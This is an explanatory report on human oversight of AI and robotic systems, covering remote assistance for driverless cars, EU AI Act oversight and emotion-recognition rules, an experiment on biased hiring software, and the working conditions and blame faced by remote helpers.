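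This role is narrower than remote assistance in one respect and broader in another. Drawing a path around a fallen branch goes beyond stopping or restarting the machine, so the manufacturer would have to justify that feature separately. But a supervisor also needs to know what the machine is doing when it has not sent a help request, and a screen that shows only those requests would not show this.

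### Driverless vehicles and the remote person

EU vehicle approval laws are also in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to the AI that drives a car. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor must be a natural person who can remotely deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres.

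The German law describes a help request step by step. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane, and a driverless shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line:

1. The shuttle puts itself into its fallback state, because continuing would break a traffic rule.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre only if the data allow a judgement and it would not endanger traffic.
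4. The shuttle checks the manoeuvre itself and refuses if it would endanger anyone.

If nobody answers, the shuttle stays where it is. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when necessary and contact the passengers after it enters its fallback state. In Austin, by contrast, the Waymo agent answered a question about a bus's signals, and the car then drove on without needing the agent's approval. Under a German-style procedure, the agent would have had to approve passing the bus. That would have made the consequence of the answer clearer, although an agent who misread the signals could still have approved the maneuver.

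Texas and California give remote staff a different legal role. Texas's Senate Bill 2807 of 2025 introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, with permits starting in 2026. A company must give emergency services a plan explaining how to reach a fleet support specialist whenever its vehicles are operating. The state can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Texas law also treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so the owner can be fined if a car fails to give way to an ambulance.

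California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, sets rules for driverless cars from July 2026. Companies must provide a telephone line for emergency services and equip each car so that responders can speak to a remote person. When officials close an area in an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law. The law did not set a fixed fine for these notices and left the response to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the companies' permits.

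These two American laws mainly protect people outside the car who need the company's help, while the German procedure governs the help the car receives. Both kinds of help failed during the San Francisco blackout. If a company used the same staff for both tasks, a power cut could leave it unable to meet either requirement, even if it could meet both on an ordinary day.

### Ethical guidelines and the shift supervisor

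The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019 and an assessment list based on them in 2020. Neither is binding. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The assessment list turns these into questions that a company can ask about its own system. The shift software illustrates how a help request could contribute to meeting four of the requirements.

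One safety question on the list is whether developers have a procedure for results with low confidence. Sending those results to a person is one such procedure. Suppose the software is unsure whether a press operator can start at 6 a.m., because two workers swapped shifts without recording it. The supervisor knows that this operator worked until 11 p.m. and would have only seven hours between shifts, while EU working-time law normally requires eleven. By telling the software this, the supervisor prevents a dangerous and probably unlawful allocation, but the software should enforce the eleven-hour rule itself whenever it has the data.

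Fairness also depends on information that records may lack. A worker who has just returned from parental leave has little recent attendance data, and a simple model might treat the absence as unreliability. If the software detects that the data are unusual, it can prompt the supervisor, who knows the reason. It will not do so if it confidently ranks the worker last, so the assessment list also recommends a way for people to report bias themselves. For shift allocation, this should be open to workers as well as the supervisor.

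How scheduling software asks a supervisor for help affects transparency. If it asks only "Assign Maria to Saturday night?", the supervisor has little basis for a decision. A better request would include that Maria and one other person have the necessary skills, that Maria worked the last two Saturdays, and that the other person's availability is uncertain. The supervisor could then give Maria a reason she can understand and dispute. Workers would still not know from this explanation how the software allocates the other shifts.

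For accountability, the factory can record the request, the information on the screen, the answer and who gave it. This complete record would support auditing and redress for harm, both of which the assessment list covers. A record of only the supervisor's name and final choice could instead make the supervisor responsible for a decision that the software had largely shaped, for instance by omitting a third qualified worker from the options.

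### Do people correct unfair output?

These requirements assume that a person will make the outcome fairer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that tested this assumption with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

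The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a substitute for work. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" version used only age, education, income and an interview score.

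Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from the fair software and 477 to receive them from the generic software. The professionals knew which version they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they chose.

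On average, professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair software removed this preference, and the generic software turned it into a preference for men. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair software did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the average gender preference. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations.

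Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discriminatory outcomes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's summary, adds that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. But the experiment had no group in which the software decided alone. The generic version of the software strongly favoured men and the professionals often ignored it, so their decisions were probably less biased than its own would have been, though they seem not to have removed the bias entirely.

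The experiment also simplified the work. The professionals saw six characteristics instead of real CVs, and some criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. Their pay rewarded choosing a productive applicant, and they faced no penalty for discrimination. A real employer may face a lawsuit, although it too may reward results more than fairness. The fair software was fair only in that it ignored gender and nationality, and income could still reveal some of the same information.

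Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that oversight was weak partly because participants put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A factory could give its shift supervisor written grounds for an override, such as an unrecorded caring duty, and a monthly comparison of who benefited from the overrides. The EU Policy Lab similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

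### Why answering questions is not oversight

The professionals in the experiment at least saw every pair of applicants. A shift supervisor who only answers help requests sees the cases that the software selects. Suppose the factory has equal numbers of women and men who can work nights, and the software allocates 200 unpopular night shifts a month. It handles 190 itself, giving 114 of them to women, and sends ten to the supervisor:

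| How the supervisor divides the ten shifts | Night shifts for women | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Five to women, five to men | 119 | 59.5% |
| All ten to men | 114 | 57% |

Even the second division, which would be unfair to the men concerned, leaves women with 14 more night shifts than an equal split would give them. To correct the remaining imbalance, the supervisor would have to reverse some of the 190 allocations that the software did not flag as doubtful. The ten cases it did flag may not reveal the pattern, because it may have flagged them for unrelated reasons, such as missing training records.

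Article 14 therefore requires more than perfect answers to help requests. An overseer must be able to monitor the system's operation and notice anomalies, which requires information beyond what the system selects. In this factory, that could be the monthly totals for women and men and a random sample of automatic allocations. The overseer also needs paid time to examine this information and the authority to reverse shifts already on the rota. Help requests are still useful evidence, because a sudden fall in their number may mean that the software has improved or that it has become overconfident.

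With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. It is debatable whether one night shift is significant enough, but a pattern of shifts that determines someone's income or childcare might be. The supervisor answered questions about ten of the decisions, but the other 190 were still automated.

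To look for some kinds of unfairness, the factory would need sensitive data, such as workers' ethnic origin or health. The 2026 amendment allows companies that use high-risk AI to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. A company may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, and it must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This permission does not oblige the factory to look for bias.

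The person who answers the software's requests can also be the overseer, but someone else should review those answers too. If the supervisor regularly spares friends from night shifts and engineers retrain the software on those decisions, it may learn to spare them without sending a request.

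## What the work does to the people who help

Oversight laws mostly protect people affected by an AI system's decisions. The people who help the system need protection too, because it uses their attention and sometimes records their eyes or brain activity.

### What brain and gaze recordings can reveal

The EEG emergency detector only has to detect when a worker has just seen something alarming, but to do so, its headset records brain activity throughout the shift. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy and sleep disorders. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes commercial products that supposedly measure workers' attention, concentration and energy from brain data. A factory headset reveals less than a hospital recording, but an employer who keeps the data could analyse them years later with better software.

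A gaze tracker that takes 20 samples per second produces 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. The robot uses these samples to find the next part, but a manager could use them to see how often a worker hesitated or looked away from the bench. A worker who looks away to think could miss a promotion if software mistakenly labels this as inattention.

Asking for consent is weak protection, because a worker who refuses the headset may fear losing their job. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers it problematic for employers to rely on workers' consent.

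### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly and the exception narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out, but they are employers' clearest indication of how the ban might apply.

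The ban covers emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, which include EEG and eye tracking. It does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. Applied to the systems in earlier sections, the guidelines suggest these results:

| Use at work | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Gaze shows which part the worker wants | Allowed, because the system infers no emotion |
| A headband detects fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
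| A robot slows down when the worker's measured stress rises | Prohibited unless the stress creates a specific danger |
| An EEG headset stops the robot when the worker is alarmed | Disputed |
| An employer uses inferred stress to assess performance | Prohibited |

An employer would probably need the safety exception to use the EEG headset, because alarm is likely to count as an emotion under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's examples of emotions include surprise, and the European Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotion" broadly. The software also seems to work by recognising the worker's alarm, since the brain patterns were similar for different faults. An engineer could still argue that the software labels each window only as "normal" or "emergency" and detects a physical response to an event, much as other software detects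 fatigue.

The argument for the exception is that a robot arm can injure people. The Commission limits "safety" to protecting life and health. It would let an employer measure stress or poor concentration if these created a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines.

The case against the headset is that it may not be necessary. In two of the three staged faults, the robot dropped or crushed a workpiece, which threatens property more than people. The employer would also have to consider less intrusive ways to prevent the same injuries, such as a laser scanner, a foot pedal or a voice command. Even a justified system must be limited in time and scale, which is hard to reconcile with recording a worker's brain activity for a whole shift.

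The exception is therefore most plausible if workers wear the headset only for two-handed tasks near a robot that could injure them, and if the employer can show that simpler protection would not be enough. It is much less plausible for error-related potentials that only help a robot choose the right part. If regulators decided that these signals reveal an emotion or intention, the employer could not claim a safety reason.

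Emotion recognition that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk, so from December 2027 it must meet the Act's requirements for sensitive uses, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. The employer needs a legal basis for recording the signals, must state the purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Health data have extra protection, which could cover an EEG recording that reveals a disorder. The Commission adds in a footnote that these systems require consent under data protection law, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's doubts about consent at work. An employer could instead rely on a legal duty to keep workers safe, but would have to show that the headset is necessary to meet it.

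### Long waits and short decisions

Most helpers wear no sensors, but the job can still be tiring. In the staffing example with 60 robots, five operators keep waits short because each is idle 40% of the time. In the rest of an eight-hour shift, each operator answers about 288 one-minute requests, often about a different robot from the one before. These figures are averages, and the actual workload varies between quiet hours and sudden surges.

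To study the quiet periods, Missy Cummings and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which 30 people each supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10 to 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half of the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, which suggests that switching attention between the screen and something else can be a sensible way to cope. An employer who punishes every glance away from the screen may therefore make the job worse without making it safer.

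Staff who accompany driverless vehicles report similar problems. *Inside AV Safety*, a study by the outsourcing company TaskUs of its own field workers, describes long waits that make it hard to stay alert, followed by emergencies that cause stress and fatigue. These staff work outdoors, so some of their complaints, such as bad weather and a lack of toilets, would not apply in a remote centre.

Hardin, Salvini and colleagues used a questionnaire and interviews to study experienced remote drivers, whereas much of the earlier research had put novices in simulators. They found that drivers adapt to controlling a vehicle from a distance but still have trouble with delay and unreliable networks. When the connection is poor, the driver is responsible for a vehicle that may not respond in time.

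Distance does not necessarily protect people from distress either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) draws on research about remote drone operators and describes how they feel powerless when sensors fail or information is missing, often just when they most need to act. They may also feel remorse even when they have broken no rule and nobody holds them responsible. Military operators face situations that a warehouse helper never will, but remote staff for driverless cars also deal with injuries. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services.

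Performance tracking can add to the pressure. At Waymo, an agent who takes longer over an unclear image may score higher on correctness but lower on handling time. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic performance monitoring increased stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. Few of the people studied did this kind of work, but the result gives employers a reason to test whether timing each answer helps.

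### Blame for the nearest person

The person who gives the last answer before an accident is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had only limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

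In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, since her job was to watch the road and she had been looking down. But Elish argues that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching, so the company's design of the job also deserved scrutiny.

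The school bus incident in Austin is a useful test of the argument because the remote agent answered a single question and never controlled the car. Two days after the safety board released its preliminary account, School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but reported further down in the article that the board had not determined a cause. The headline fits Elish's prediction that people blame the operator soon after a publicised event, before a full investigation.

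Other reactions do not fit it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked why the car had followed unsafe advice. Koopman had already pointed to the company's decisions, such as its refusal of the school district's request to suspend service while buses were picking up and dropping off children. He also warned against drawing conclusions before the investigators did. The NTSB did not name the agent, and it published the exact question the car had sent, which helps outsiders judge whether the wording contributed.

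The agent gave a wrong answer and the car then drove on, so the agent had some causal responsibility. Moral responsibility usually also requires enough understanding of the situation. Whether the agent had that understanding depends on what they could see and whether they knew that "No" would allow the car to pass the bus.

Operators may also blame themselves for outcomes they could not prevent. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The software offered them six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Having two actions to choose from may therefore be enough to make a helper feel responsible, even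 if neither could have prevented the accident. The participants were not professionals and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment cannot show how long such a feeling would last.

The public does not always blame the operator. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which humans were blamed for crashes even when automation limited their ability to intervene, but also evidence that more automation can shift blame towards companies. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame.

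This supports the argument that logging every answer can protect workers. A log that includes the image, the wording, the available buttons and the number of waiting requests could show that a worker had only a blurred picture and no way to answer "cannot tell". The worker needs access to the full record, because an employer facing a lawsuit may prefer to release only part of it.

### Helpers abroad and out of sight

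About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work in two cities in the Philippines. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter asked the US Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety and national security. The senator's office adds that staff abroad need only a local driving licence, may know US traffic rules less well, and may work under weaker data protection and cybersecurity laws.

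Waymo replies that its agents only advise, that the car can reject their advice, and that a team in the United States handles crashes. Neither side gives error rates for each centre, which would be the most useful evidence. The agent in the Austin incident worked in Michigan, so moving all the jobs to the United States would not have prevented that mistake, although one case doesn't show which centre makes more mistakes. Waymo could find out by sending the same recorded requests to agents in every centre and comparing their answers.

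Whether overseas staff are safe helpers is a separate question from whether their employer treats them fairly. A US licence would not raise anyone's pay or shorten a shift, and a ban on overseas helpers could take away jobs that Filipino workers value. The senator's five main findings concern the frequency of help, location, licences, delay and unsafe advice, but not pay, hours or rest.

Disclosure matters for both questions. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" in 2019 for human labour that customers mistake for automation. Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, but the senator's office says the public largely didn't know the industry used such workers before its inquiry. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo revealed that some of its remote assistants were in the Philippines. Passengers who don't know that a car has human helpers have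 no reason to ask how the company treats those helpers. Companies could publish the number of helpers and their locations, employers, pay and shift lengths without revealing how the software works.

### Safer, more skilled and more accessible work

The strongest argument for remote help is that it can move people away from danger, as in underground mines. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) expect AI in industrial machines to remove people from harsh environments and reduce their mental burden. Both work for ABB, which makes industrial automation, and they give no injury figures to support this forecast. The physical benefit is easy to believe for a mine, but the mental benefit is less certain because the work involves long waits and sudden emergencies.

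Some of the evidence for new skilled work comes from the outsourcing company TaskUs. Many of the field workers it interviewed enjoyed working outdoors, and former drivers and security staff saw the role as a way to build technical skills. They were also proud of contributing to public safety. The company has an interest in presenting the work favourably, though it also reported the stress. Researchers would need to follow workers into their next jobs to find out whether the skills last, especially since software updates may remove the routine requests that give workers practice.

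Remote work can also suit people who cannot drive or stand at a machine. Motional told the senator's office that a few of its remote helpers have no driving licence because of a physical disability. Requiring every remote helper to hold a licence would exclude them from work they already do. An exam on traffic rules, with tests on recorded requests, would check the relevant knowledge without requiring anyone to drive.

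### Safeguards for helpers

An EEG headset can process the signal on the device and send the robot only two messages, "stop" and "poor electrode contact". It can delete the raw recording within seconds, so that the employer never receives it. Engineers may still need some data to investigate false stops or an accident, so the headset could keep a few seconds from before and after each stop, encrypted so that opening them requires both a safety engineer and a workers' representative. An eye tracker could report only which part the worker selected and discard the path their eyes took to reach it.

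Even with on-device processing, the data that leave the device need rules on use and deletion. The European Commission says that employers may not reuse emotion data collected for safety for other purposes, such as assessing performance. A workplace agreement could extend this rule to gaze records and logs of help requests, and set a fixed date for deleting them. An exception for retraining the model should require engineers to remove names first. Auditors would still need to measure error rates, but they could report them by type of request instead of ranking individuals.

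Helpers also need the right to answer "I don't know", and that answer has to trigger a next step. In the drone experiment, participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting everything could not resolve the situation. At work, "I don't know" could send the request to a second person with a better view, while the machine waits or moves to its fallback state. Managers should not count the answer as a failure or include it in handling-time targets. If one kind of request often gets this answer, engineers should change the question or the camera.

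Rest rules have to cover quiet periods as well as busy ones. An operator who has waited two hours for a request has not had a break, because they could not leave the screen. EU law requires employers to interrupt screen work periodically with breaks or other activities, but it does not protect agents in Michigan or Manila. A company with several centres would therefore need one rule for all of them. The rule could set a maximum time at the screen, guarantee relief during surges, and let an agent stop work after dealing with an injury. Each measure requires spare staff, so managers have to allow for that when they decide how many operators to employ.

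Workers can identify many of these problems before a system goes into use. *Development and application of a human-centric co-creation design method* (Waschull and Emmanouilidis, 2022) tested workshops that encouraged participants to identify human-factors problems early in the design of planned uses of AI in manufacturing. Projects more often involve workers and other stakeholders only when setting requirements or testing the finished system. The study did not measure whether the resulting jobs were better.

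A workshop gives workers influence only if the company acts on what they say. Tan and Hoffmann report that workers and works councils, which represent employees within a company, fear surveillance and replacement by machines. German law gives these councils a say in introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. In return for agreeing to a gaze tracker, a council could require a trial period, access to the logs, and the right to have the tracker switched off if managers use it to rate people.
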